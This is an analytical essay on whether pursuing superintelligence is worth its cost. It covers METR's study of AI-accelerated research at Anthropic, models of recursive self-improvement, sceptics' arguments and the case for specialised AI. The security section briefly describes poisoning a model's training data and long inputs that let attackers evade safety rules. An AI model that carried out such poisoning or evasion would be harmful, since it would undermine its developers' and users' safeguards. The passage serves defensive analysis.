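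Smith (2025) reports in *Ex-Google CEO says superintelligence is tech’s holy grail* that a month earlier Schmidt had called superintelligence the industry's holy grail and electricity its natural limit. He isn't sceptical about the technology, so the essay is about priorities, and someone who expects superintelligence eventually can still agree with it.

China has a policy of wide AI adoption. In August 2025 its State Council, the national cabinet, published a plan called "AI Plus", which aims for AI devices and agents to reach more than 70% adoption by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. The plan covers areas including industry, science, consumer goods and public services. The IEA also describes China as particularly focused on applying AI across its economy. China is spending less than American companies are. Early in 2026, in Village View's *Can AI Success Cost the U.S. Its Edge?* (2026),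 the law professor Tim Wu put American companies' AI infrastructure spending over the past year at more than $350 billion and China's total at about $100 billion.

That difference is only partly a choice, because the United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China. Epoch AI estimates in *Our latest work* that Huawei's AI data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. A country that can't buy enough chips to lead in frontier AI has good reason to concentrate on adoption, whatever it would do with more chips. Some Chinese developers, such as DeepSeek, also say they are trying to build AGI.

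Good evidence supports Schmidt and Xu's concern about adoption. An IEA survey of energy companies found that the largest obstacle to using more AI was a lack of digital skills. Scattered data and worries about privacy and security also held the companies back. A more capable model may help a little, but it can't make an electricity company share its data or train its engineers. Such a company may gain more from a year of work with an existing model than from a new one.

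The argument is less convincing about what AI developers should have done. A developer that had stopped research in August 2025 to promote its existing models would by now have lost many customers to its rivals. Adoption and better models also support each other, since many businesses began to use coding agents only once the agents were reliable enough.

Wide adoption wouldn't save much electricity or many data centres either, because Chinese factories and American offices would both run their AI on servers, and agents need far more computing than chatbots. Schmidt and Xu's proposal would mainly free up research computing, along with the attention of executives and some very highly paid researchers.

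### Where else the money would go

Defenders of the boom reply that private money would not otherwise go to the clinics or clean energy that critics prefer. This is mostly right for large companies and for SSI's investors. If Meta cancelled a data centre, it would probably build something else, buy back shares or pay a dividend.

The boom may still displace other spending. If the technology companies borrowed less, other borrowers could probably borrow more cheaply. The economist Aleksandar Tomic warned, in Quiroz-Gutierrez's article, that the companies' growing debts could raise the cost of capital for other businesses. Ma (2025), in *Massive AI spending has a ‘crowding out’ effect*, reports a similar worry from Neil Dutta of Renaissance Macro Research, who thinks the rush to build data centres could make it harder to build houses. The realistic alternative to a data centre is therefore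 some mixture of homes, factories and consumer spending rather than a clinic, but that mixture still has value.

Data centres displace other buyers most visibly in markets where manufacturers can't quickly increase supply. The IEA expects the shortage of high-speed memory for AI chips to last until at least the end of 2027. Orders for gas turbines rose by 70% in 2025, and turbines are now in short supply. A city that needs one to replace an old power station has to compete with data centre developers, wherever the developers' money came from. The shortages should ease over several years as factories expand, so the displacement is greatest while the boom is growing fastest.

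The reply about private capital doesn't apply to public money. If a state gives a data centre a tax exemption, it gives up revenue that could have paid for schools or clinics. Governments can also tax the companies, without stopping the boom, and spend the proceeds on what the critics want. Profitable AI companies would give them more to tax.

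## METR's study of Anthropic: can AI research speed itself up to superintelligence?

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published a method for turning its present models into superintelligence. Both expect AI to find many of the missing steps by taking over AI research. Success could repay the money spent on automating research many times over, while failure would strengthen the argument from critics such as Newport that the firms are paying for something they can't build. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests frontier models, published a study of how far this automation has gone at Anthropic.

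### How recursive self-improvement would work

A researcher who has an idea for a better way to train a model writes the code, runs a small experiment and looks at the results. Most ideas fail, and the few that work go into the next large training run. Recursive self-improvement would speed up this cycle in stages:

1. A model becomes good enough to do part of the work, such as writing the code.
2. Its developer uses it for research, and the researchers get through more ideas in a month.
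3. The next model therefore arrives sooner, or turns out better, and can do more of the work.
4. The developer hands over more and more, including the choice of what to try, until AI builds its successor without people.

The first two stages have clearly happened. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's typical engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024, although Anthropic thinks this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude now writes more than 80 percent* gives two more of the company's figures. Claude succeeded at 76% of the hardest and vaguest coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. On a recurring test in which new models have to make training code run faster, the speed-up rose from about threefold in May 2025 to about 52-fold in April 2026.

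None of this measures how much sooner the next model arrives. Faster code doesn't help much if researchers have to wait for chips or have run out of good ideas. Finding out whether the third stage has begun requires measuring how fast the models themselves improve.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment apart from free use of Claude, mostly for analysing the data. It didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

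The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number. METR compared how fast the scores of successive Claude models rose before and after October 2025. They rose 1.9 times as fast afterward (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), so Anthropic made about two years' worth of progress in one year.

Other reasonable ways of analysing the same scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR added models from other developers, the figure was 1.4. That might mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or that other firms tune their models more closely to the benchmarks. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, but that 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not be surprising.

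It also matters whether progress sped up or the scores jumped once. Claude Mythos Preview, released in 2026, was much stronger than earlier models, but one jump doesn't imply that the next will come sooner. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that a single jump could explain the results from public models alone, but argues that the unreleased models METR included rule that out. The forum user dprkay (2026) reanalyzes METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform*, allowing for both a jump and a steeper slope, and estimates that the new slope is about 1.6 to 1.7 times the old one. So progress probably did accelerate, but its pace may have been less than double the old one for much of 2026.

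METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. It is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, but thinks other factors probably contributed when the acceleration began in late 2025. Hiring may be one. As dprkay points out, two of the 11 researchers METR quotes mentioned it, and one of them called it the biggest factor. By METR's account, Claude has sped up research that people still lead. METR found that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers described "signs of life".

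### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the study, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other AI developers move faster. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks, and METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the speed-up. METR published a table of what it had seen but could not describe, and it acknowledges that much of the hidden evidence had more than one plausible interpretation.

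Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement on the 80%, and to some extent on the doubling. METR gave them reason to by disclosing its own weak points. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict checked the person's work. METR also warned that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. But no one outside can repeat the analysis, and the public scores alone are consistent with anything from a slight acceleration to almost a tripling.

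Anthropic's estimates were close to METR's. In the public version of a document released in August, Anthropic had said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just under two and considered a higher figure plausible. Using numbers from that version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a speedup factor of 1.97.

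The factor of two matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a warning threshold at progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, if AI is plausibly the reason. Anthropic has told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Ajeya Cotra argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that the company has already met it. She works at METR but took no part in the study and saw only the public version. In a companion review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

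### How much labour it takes to double progress

A doubling of progress requires much more than a doubling of researchers' output, because researchers also need chips to test their ideas. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, uses a simple model of this:

progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Progress here means the pace of software improvements, such as better training methods. Labour is the work of people and AI together. The exponents determine how much each input matters. Because they add up to 1, doubling both inputs doubles progress.

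| Change in inputs | Calculation | Pace of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Twice the labour | 2^0.55 | 1.46 times |
| Twice the research compute | 2^0.45 | 1.37 times |
| Twice as much of both | 2^0.55 × 2^0.45 | 2 times |
| Ten times the labour | 10^0.55 | 3.5 times |

To double progress through labour alone, a firm needs 2^(1/0.55), or about 3.5, times as much labour. Greenblatt sets a demanding standard for such a multiple. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a fourfold speed-up means that AI helps a firm as much as if its technical staff could work four hours for every hour that passes, without tiring, which is a much greater achievement than producing eight times as much code.

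METR's doubling may require even more labour. AECI measures the models' capability, which also improves as training runs get bigger. Suppose that software and bigger runs each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. If bigger runs still contribute one unit and the total rises from two to four, software must contribute three, so it must improve three times as fast. In Greenblatt's model, this takes about 7.4 times the labour. Cotra uses slightly different assumptions and gets four to nine times. She then raises her estimate to about ten because researchers use up the easy ideas first.

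Anthropic's employees have informally estimated their own speed-up from AI at about 12 times, which is close to Cotra's figure of ten. This is weak support, because people can easily misjudge how long their work would have taken without AI. Cotra also acknowledges that the right figure could be much higher or lower than ten.

### Tadepalli's case for chips

The calculation changes if Anthropic also gave its researchers more chips. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026), Karthik Tadepalli accepts that research has sped up but thinks METR gave AI too much credit. When AI makes researchers more productive, they have more ideas to test, so each chip becomes more valuable. If AI doubles their output, a sensible firm will also double their computing power. Progress then doubles, with 55% of the effect due to labour and 45% to computing.

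If that split applies to the 80% that METR credits to AI, AI's own share drops to 44%, research compute accounts for 36%, and other causes still account for 20%. On this breakdown, AI sped up progress by a factor of about 1.36, extra computing by 1.28 and everything else by 1.15, which together multiply to a doubling.

METR's finding about training compute doesn't settle the matter, because a firm can run many more experiments without growing its large training runs any faster. Some of METR's interviews support Tadepalli. One researcher felt limited only by ideas and compute, no longer by code, according to Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post.

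Tadepalli's weakest assumption is that a firm can keep buying chips at the same price. Anthropic spent $5 billion on short-term computing contracts in a single quarter of 2026, so extra capacity was not cheap. If each doubling of research compute makes the next chip 2.5 times as expensive, the firm buys much less computing. A fourfold gain in researchers' output would then justify only about 1.5 times the computing, and AI would account for about 80% of the two inputs' combined effect. Tadepalli concedes that the price probably rises, according to Barlark. But he calculates that if faster researchers are of little use without more chips, AI's share stays below 75% even when each doubling makes the next chip four times as expensive. Another objection is that Anthropic may have been too slow to move chips into research. Tadepalli doubts this, because AI's share would then reach 80% only if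 the firm had made less than a third of the ideal adjustment after a year. Outsiders can't check, because Anthropic hasn't published how fast its research compute grew.

Both sides may be right. If the extra chips were worth buying only because Claude had made the researchers faster, then Claude in one sense caused the whole gain, and METR may have counted it that way. But without the chips, much of the gain would not have happened. As with joint costs in accounting, there is no single correct way to divide the gain between the two.

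Whether the firm is wasting resources depends more on how much it has to buy than on how credit for the progress is divided. In Tadepalli's account, a firm that doubles its progress has also doubled its research compute, so it gets no more progress per chip than before. Without AI, though, doubling the chips would have brought only 1.37 times the progress. AI would therefore be preventing diminishing returns on the firm's growing research spending without reducing that spending.

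### When acceleration would run away

Research keeps accelerating only if each model speeds up the work by more than the difficulty of the next improvement increases. The table uses Greenblatt's formula to show how long each later model would take if the next one takes 12 months to develop and every new model doubles the labour available for research.

| Assumptions | First model | Second | Third | Fourth |
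|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed research compute; every model equally hard to develop | 12 months | 8.2 | 5.6 | 3.8 |
| Fixed research compute; each model 1.5 times as hard as the last | 12 months | 12.3 | 12.6 | 12.9 |
| Research compute doubles with every model; each is 1.5 times as hard | 12 months | 9.0 | 6.8 | 5.1 |

With fixed computing and constant difficulty, the waits shrink so quickly that an endless series of models would fit into about 38 months. Some physical limit would stop this in practice, but the example shows that a shortage of chips doesn't by itself prevent a runaway. Difficulty would have to rise by a factor of more than 1.46 with each model to prevent one, because doubling labour speeds up the work by that factor.

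Doubling the chips each time can offset up to a twofold rise in difficulty. But the firm would need to double its research compute in nine months, then seven, then five. Chip factories take years to build, and the AI doing the research needs some of the same chips. After a few rounds the supply of compute would fall behind, and the waits would stop shrinking unless software improvements had become easy enough to find without the extra compute.

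Specialists disagree about which case is most realistic. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* describes some who expect better software alone to compress years of progress into one year, and others who expect harder problems or a lack of chips to stop the feedback loop. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration in the next 12 months. Cotra calculates that, on a naive extrapolation, superintelligence would arrive within a year. But one observed doubling fits every case in the table, since a firm that has just learned to use coding agents could get one large gain and then smaller ones.

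The rise in difficulty is also hard to measure. Some estimates of past software progress could change almost tenfold under different statistical assumptions, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. Epoch AI adds that much of the progress may have come from better data and from a few methods that help mainly in large training runs. If so, an AI researcher can't find the best methods by running thousands of small experiments, and computing power should have more weight than it does in Greenblatt's model.

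Without a runaway, a firm could still reach superintelligence by making one better model a year, assuming that enough of these improvements would lead to superintelligence at all. This would take longer, and the firm would have to pay for every year of it.

### Newport's missing inventions

In September 2026 Newport denied this assumption. He argued that many key inventions are missing, that bigger language models won't make up for their absence, and that saying AI will come up with them is a way to avoid naming them. A model that is excellent at improving language models might only produce better language models until that approach stops yielding improvements.

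METR's study doesn't refute Sutskever, who is looking for a better principle of learning. The benchmarks behind the study consist mainly of well-specified tasks, and inventing a new kind of learning isn't one. Some specific gaps in current models have also been identified. GPT-5, for example, scored zero for storing new long-term memories. If Claude had already produced an invention of the kind Sutskever wants, METR probably wouldn't have described its independent contributions as signs of life.

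However, Newport's description of self-improvement as a trope from the 1960s is out of date. METR has measured, imprecisely, how much a machine can help to design its successor, which Good could only imagine, and found that it probably helps a lot. Kaplan credits better algorithms with most of the recent gains, so the firms are not just making models bigger. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis suggests that AI can contribute new ideas where experts had been stuck for more than a century.

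Developers have also repeatedly built abilities they couldn't have specified beforehand, as the history behind OpenAI's perplexity chart shows. Not knowing how to build superintelligence is therefore a good reason to doubt anyone's predicted date for it, but a weaker reason to think more research won't achieve it.

### Kelly's many kinds of intelligence

Kevin Kelly, a technology writer and founding editor of *Wired*, objects to the idea of superintelligence itself. In The Technium's *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, written years before ChatGPT, he argues that intelligence consists of many separate abilities and can't be placed on one scale. A squirrel remembers where it hid thousands of acorns, which no person could do, but that doesn't make squirrels more intelligent than people overall. Machines collectively beat us at every physical task, but no single machine can do everything an average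 person can. Kelly expects AI to develop the same way, into many strange minds that each surpass us in some ways but not in all.

He is right that "smarter than people" needs a definition, and that one index such as AECI can hide large gaps. A model could raise its score by getting better at coding and mathematics while staying poor at learning from experience. An AI that kept improving on the tasks its makers measure might therefore appear to be approaching superintelligence when its abilities were only becoming more uneven.

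But superintelligence doesn't require a single scale. Bostrom, like Morris and colleagues, compares a system with people field by field and calls it superintelligent if it does better in nearly all of them. One model would have to combine these abilities. Today's general-purpose models write software, prove theorems and draft contracts, so the engineering trade-offs that Kelly thought would prevent this have turned out to be much less restrictive than he expected. Recursive self-improvement requires even fewer abilities, because an AI only has to be good at AI research to speed it up.

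Kelly also found no evidence that AI's performance, as opposed to the resources put into it, was growing exponentially. At least one measure of performance now is. According to Williams, the length of software tasks that models can complete with a 50% success rate has doubled every three to four months since 2024, which makes it eight to 16 times longer each year. He cites *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. Software tasks are only part of intelligence, but Kelly said he could find no exponential gains anywhere.

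He was more perceptive about what he calls "thinkism", the belief that a lack of intelligence is all that holds back progress. No amount of thought will show how a human cell ages if nobody has done the experiments. AI research has the same limitation, and the 0.45 exponent on computing is a rough measure of it. But AI researchers can run their experiments on chips in hours or weeks, while a biologist may have to wait years to see how patients respond. A superintelligence could therefore arrive long before it cures cancer.

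### Direction and speed

In his assessment of the sceptics, Williams similarly separates where AI is heading from how fast or how far it will go. He divides the case for superintelligence into three predictions, each combining a direction with a speed or extent: AI will soon automate AI research, this will quickly produce systems far beyond people, and those systems will transform the world shortly afterwards. He thinks that even if the sceptics' best arguments succeed, they show only that progress may be slower, superintelligence more uneven and its effects more gradual than enthusiasts expect.

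One of his reasons for doubt is that predictions of the fastest transformation in history deserve a low probability until there is strong evidence for them. That is a reasonable starting point, but it has led people to underestimate AI before. Greenblatt, who knows the subject well, had expected AI research to speed up by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, according to Mowshowitz. Williams also points to the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, whose 2021 sketch of the next five years of AI proved largely accurate.

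But Williams is too quick to treat the direction as settled. A curve can rise for years and then flatten below the level that matters, as Newport and Sutskever expect with present methods. The evidence from late 2026 makes it unreasonable to be confident that this will happen, but doesn't rule it out.

The most developed argument about speed comes from Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton. In their April 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", they distinguish between advances in AI methods, the products firms make with them, and people's adoption of those products. Each step takes time. Factory owners, for example, gained little from electric motors until they had redesigned their factories around them, which took decades. People will rightly adopt AI even more slowly in hospitals and other places where mistakes are dangerous.

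Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that extra intelligence always brings extra power. They predicted that AI would not do much better than trained people at forecasting world events, because chance limits how well anyone can forecast them. This argument is stronger than Kelly's suggestion that human intelligence might be close to the maximum, because it applies only where there is a particular reason for a limit. Mathematics has no such limit near the human level. In November 2025 they narrowed their thesis, agreeing in a joint article with Kokotajlo and others that if AI matching people across the board were built and deployed soon, it would not be a normal technology. Their argument is therefore mostly about less capable AI, and it doesn't show that firms can't match people across the board.

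So far the economy has behaved much as they expected. AI barely shows up in American productivity figures, even though Anthropic's revenue grew 13-fold in a year. The doubling that METR found at Anthropic is compatible with this, because an AI laboratory is an especially easy place to adopt AI. Unlike at a hospital or a power company, the staff understand the product, the work is already on computers, and nobody needs a regulator's permission to let Claude write an experiment.

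Slow adoption can make pursuing superintelligence a bad investment even if it succeeds. If SSI builds superintelligence on time, but customers take another ten years to use it well enough to pay for it, the break-even chance for the investor in the earlier example rises from 4% to about 16%. The delay matters less to society, because at a discount rate of 3% a year it raises the break-even chance by only about a third.

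## The proposal by LeCun and others to specialise AI

If superintelligence takes a long time to arrive, or customers take a long time to use it well, systems built for particular jobs look like a better use of money. In February 2026 Judah Goldfeder, Philippe Wyder, Yann LeCun and Ravid Shwartz-Ziv went further and argued that AI research should aim for specialisation however fast it progresses. LeCun won the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, and used to be Meta's chief AI scientist. He now works at AMI Labs on an alternative to today's language models, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity in the foothills of the singularity*, so he has both expertise and a stake in the argument.

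### Superhuman but not general

Goldfeder and colleagues defend five positions:

1. Human intelligence is not general in any meaningful way.
2. AI can be extremely useful without being general.
3. Industry and academia don't agree on what AGI means.
4. The existing definitions are inadequate.
5. Researchers should aim for "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence" (SAI), probably through self-supervised learning and world models.

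In self-supervised learning, a model learns from unlabelled data by predicting parts of it, as language models do with text. A world model is a system's internal simulation of how its surroundings will respond to its actions, which the system can use to plan.

Goldfeder and colleagues' main example for the first position is Magnus Carlsen, who is widely considered the best human chess player ever but is easily beaten by ordinary computer programs. They conclude that people are bad at chess and that Carlsen is good only by human standards. In their view, people think of themselves as general because they don't notice the tasks they are hopeless at.

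An SAI could learn to outperform people at anything they can do, and to do useful tasks that they can't. Its makers would measure it by how quickly it picks up new skills. An SAI resembles Sutskever's idea of a brilliant, eager 15-year-old, and one that had finished learning most fields would be a superintelligence under Bostrom's definition. The four authors object to generality but not to superhuman ability, so their paper doesn't support the view that superintelligence is impossible or too dangerous to build.

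LeCun and others judge rival goals by whether they are feasible, consistent and possible to assess. They argue that OpenAI's definition of AGI can't be assessed because the list of economically valuable work keeps growing, and that the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues is inconsistent because matching a well-educated adult isn't truly general. The second objection is only to the word "general", which a firm could stop using without changing its budget. SAI is also difficult to assess, because someone has to choose the new tasks on which to measure its learning speed, and they leave open how to decide which tasks are useful.

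### Dividing a finite supply of energy

Goldfeder and colleagues argue that a system with finite energy will do better if it uses that energy on a limited set of tasks. With 100 units of energy, it can use ten units on each of ten tasks, but only a tenth of a unit on each of a thousand. As the number of tasks approaches infinity, the energy available for each approaches zero.

The arithmetic is right if the tasks have nothing in common. But suppose that each of 100 tasks needs one unit, and that 0.8 of that unit goes on abilities they all require, such as understanding English. Separate systems would need 100 units. One general system would need the 0.8 units for shared abilities only once, for a total of 0.8 + 100 × 0.2, or 20.8 units. With the full 100 units, its makers could put nearly five times as much into both the shared abilities and each task.

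The four authors accept that learning several tasks together can help when the tasks share structure, but they warn of negative transfer, in which tasks compete for a model's capacity or pull its weights in opposite directions, making it worse at some of them. As evidence that specialisation still wins, they cite models in which a small component, the router, picks which of many "experts", or subsets of the model's parameters, should process each piece of text. The other experts stay idle, which saves computing, but the developer still trains the router and the experts together and sells them as one product. Such models are good evidence for specialisation inside a general-purpose model, but they give only weak support for building a separate system for each job.

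They also think that language models are a poor route to their goal, because these models produce text one token at a time and their mistakes accumulate. If each step has a chance *e* of going wrong, the chance of completing *n* steps without a mistake is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. At a 1% error rate, that is 37% for 100 steps and 0.004% for 1,000. The formula assumes that the model cannot correct its mistakes. Coding agents routinely correct theirs by running their programs and reading the error messages, which helps explain why they can complete much longer software tasks than they could in 2024.

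### The No Free Lunch theorem

Goldfeder and colleagues present the energy argument as another way of putting the No Free Lunch theorem, which Wolpert and Macready (1997) proved in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*. The original theorem is about search. An algorithm tries possible solutions one at a time, sees a score for each, and looks for a good one. Let X be a finite set of solutions and Y a finite set of scores. A problem *f* gives every solution in X a score from Y. An algorithm *a* that has tried *m* different solutions has a list *d* of *m* scores. For any two algorithms a₁ and a₂, and any *m* and *d*:

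Σ P(d | f, m, a₁) = Σ P(d | f, m, a₂)

Both sums run over every possible problem *f*, and P is the probability that the algorithm gets that particular list of scores on that problem. Across all problems, a given list is as common with one algorithm as with any other. A clever method therefore performs the same on average as random guessing, or as a method that deliberately looks for the worst solution.

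Wolpert also proved a version for learning, which covers predictions about examples outside the training data. Suppose, for example, that a problem consists of three questions, each with the answer 0 or 1, so that there are eight possible problems. A learner sees the first two answers and predicts the third. Each pair of first answers fits two problems, one ending in 0 and the other in 1, so any rule for predicting the third answer is right on exactly four of the eight.

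Without 010 and 101, the two problems in which the answer changes twice, the rule "repeat the second answer" is right on four of the remaining six problems, and the opposite rule is right on only two. So a little structure in the problems is enough to make one method better than another.

The theorem doesn't support specialised systems over general ones. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) illustrates it by comparing a general-purpose method with a specialised one. Their average performance over all possible problems is identical, because the specialised method's success in one area is offset by failure elsewhere. Choosing between them requires knowing which problems will come up.

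The theorem also doesn't address energy use. Wolpert and Macready count how many different solutions an algorithm tries and explicitly leave out measures such as running time. Their theorem therefore can't show how a firm should divide its computing resources, and the energy argument needs separate support.

The average also includes problems that nobody has. According to Igel and Toussaint's *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, all algorithms perform equally on a set of equally likely problems if and only if shuffling the scores among the solutions always produces another problem in the set. For photographs, a world where "cat" and "dog" were randomly assigned to pictures would have to be as likely as ours. Igel and Toussaint think practical problems are unlikely to meet this condition.

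In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases* (2023), Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues tried to identify what real problems have in common. They used Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces the data. A very short program can produce a million alternating zeros and ones, but almost certainly not the results of a million coin tosses. At most one in 2⁹⁹ random strings can be compressed by 100 bits or more, but real data sets can be compressed a great deal.

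Neural networks also favour simple patterns, even in data very unlike the kind they were designed for. Goldblum and colleagues rearranged tables of data, including records of airline delays and clicks on advertisements, into images and gave them to networks built to recognise pictures. The tables had no spatial structure, yet the networks learned from them well enough for the researchers to prove limits on their error rates. Untrained language models also favoured simple sequences.

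Wolpert (2020) warns in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* that this reply can't rest only on the fact that real problems are not uniformly distributed, because some other uneven distribution might favour a different algorithm. Performance depends on how well the algorithm matches the problems that arise. He regards a preference for short programs as one more assumption about the world, which is fair, but a lot of evidence supports that assumption. A developer only needs it to hold for the work its customers want done.

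Goldblum and colleagues show that one *kind* of learner can handle many problems, but not that one *trained model* will be as good as a specialist on each of them. AlphaFold, the best example LeCun and his co-authors give, is therefore still a good argument for specialising in protein structures.

### Hassabis and Musk on general intelligence

The paper continues an argument from December 2025. LeCun said on a podcast that there was no such thing as general intelligence, and Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was "just plain incorrect", as The Decoder reports in *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, sided with Hassabis.

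Hassabis said LeCun had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some extent in what it is learning. But he argued that a general system, like a Turing machine (an idealised computer with unlimited memory), can in theory learn anything computable if it has enough time, memory and data. He thinks human brains and today's large models both come close to this. As for Carlsen, Hassabis found it more remarkable that people whose brains evolved for hunting and gathering had invented chess at all.

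Goldfeder and colleagues answer that unlimited time and memory are irrelevant, because real brains have neither and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. For example, a panel of ten on-off switches has 1,024 settings, and there are about 10³⁰⁸ ways to assign a yes or no to each setting, of which a brain could learn only a few.

Nobody wants to learn most of them, however, since nearly all are random noise. Hassabis and the four authors can both be right, because he is talking about what a brain could learn with unlimited resources and they are talking about what it learns with the resources it has. But a firm needs to know how much the tasks that people will pay for have in common, and neither side measures that.

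### Security and specification

Some arguments for specialisation don't depend on whether it improves performance. *A case for specialisation in non-human entities* (El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine, 2025) argues that general systems are harder to secure.

An attacker can poison a model by slipping harmful examples into its training data. The main defence is to discard examples that look unusual. The more parameters a model has, the more widely legitimate examples scatter, which makes harmful ones harder to spot. A general model also learns from text collected all over the web, where unusual examples are common. Privacy is harder to protect in a model with more parameters, because the standard way to hide an individual's data is to add some noise to every parameter. And a model that accepts very long inputs gives attackers more opportunities to get around its safety rules.

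El-Mhamdi and colleagues recommend building complex systems from separate modules, each with access only to what it needs. A module that translates letters doesn't need the internet or the user's webcam, so a hacker who takes control of it can do only limited damage. Engineers can also test each module against a specification, an exact statement of what it should do. Nobody could write a comparable specification for a chatbot, but SHA-256, a widely used function that turns any file into a short digital fingerprint, has one precisely defined job, and cryptographers have been able to study it for decades.

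Nobody could write a complete specification for many narrow systems either. A program that reads mammograms has a single job, but its makers can't list every way a tumour may look. El-Mhamdi and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty for translation, drafting emails and recommending content. They suggest specifying who decides how such a system should behave, much as a constitution sets out how a country makes laws without listing the right punishment for every crime.

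Their definition of a specialised system also limits what the argument implies about costs. It covers any system that outsiders can ask to do only a few things, however large the underlying model is. A translation service that runs on an enormous language model would count. So a firm could follow much of their advice by restricting what its general-purpose model can do for each customer, without saving anything on training.

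They also concede that a statistical result, Stein's paradox, supports the other side. Under standard assumptions, a statistician who has to estimate three or more unrelated quantities can reduce the total expected error by pooling the data instead of estimating each quantity separately. El-Mhamdi and colleagues reply that pooling may need far more computing and that some of the pooled data may be private or poisoned. Pooling can also make the estimate of one particular quantity worse even as it reduces the total error, so a hospital that cares only about mammograms could still be right to want a specialised system.

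### Three traps that affect resources

El-Mhamdi and Tighanimine also co-wrote, with 14 others, a broader attack on AGI as a research goal, so the two papers are not independent. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul et al., 2025) describes six traps that talk of AGI makes worse. Three of them, Illusion of Consensus, Supercharging Bad Science and Presuming Value-Neutrality, are mainly about unclear concepts, weak experiments and hidden values. The other three have more to do with resources.

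- **Goal Lottery.** Researchers adopt a goal because of luck or incentives instead of its merits. Neural networks, for example, owe part of their success to the availability of chips that happened to suit them.
- **Generality Debt.** Developers rely on a tool's flexibility to put off deciding what it is for. A hospital that buys a general assistant without choosing which errors it should reduce will still have to choose, and test, later on.
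- **Normalized Exclusion.** Research leaves out people and disciplines that could improve it. One cause is money, because even leading universities have a fraction of the computing that large companies use, which gives the companies more say over the field's goals.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend dividing computing power more evenly among many goals. The history they cite partly supports this. Researchers neglected neural networks for decades while industry invested heavily in expert systems, programs that follow hand-written rules. If everyone had backed expert systems, today's models, which are neural networks, might not exist.

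Diminishing returns also favour spreading resources. In Greenblatt's model of AI research, a firm that gave up half its research computing would still progress at 0.5^0.45, or about 73%, of its previous pace. Society would gain if that computing achieved more elsewhere than the 27% of its pace that the firm lost. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues don't estimate what it would achieve, and they can't make companies share their chips. Governments could follow their advice more easily, because they can choose which projects get time on publicly funded computers.

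### How many narrow systems cost as much as one general model

Suppose, using invented figures, that a general-purpose model costs $5 billion to develop and a narrow system for one task costs $20 million. If the two do each task equally well, specialisation saves money only when there are fewer than 250 tasks ($5 billion / $20 million).

Narrow systems are often smaller and cheaper to run. If each one saves $4.5 million in running costs over its lifetime, its net cost is $15.5 million and the break-even point rises to about 323 tasks. In general:

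break-even number of tasks = F / (c − s)

F is the fixed cost of the general model, c is the cost of a narrow system, and s is what the narrow system saves in running costs. Other reasonable assumptions can change the answer a good deal.

| Assumptions | Calculation, in $ millions | Break-even number of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Each narrow system costs $20 million | 5,000 / 20 | 250 |
| It also saves $4.5 million in running costs | 5,000 / (20 − 4.5) | about 323 |
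| In addition, adapting the general model costs $2 million per task | 5,000 / (20 − 4.5 − 2) | about 370 |
| As in the first row, but the general model lasts one year and each narrow system lasts four | 5,000 / (20 / 4) | 1,000 |

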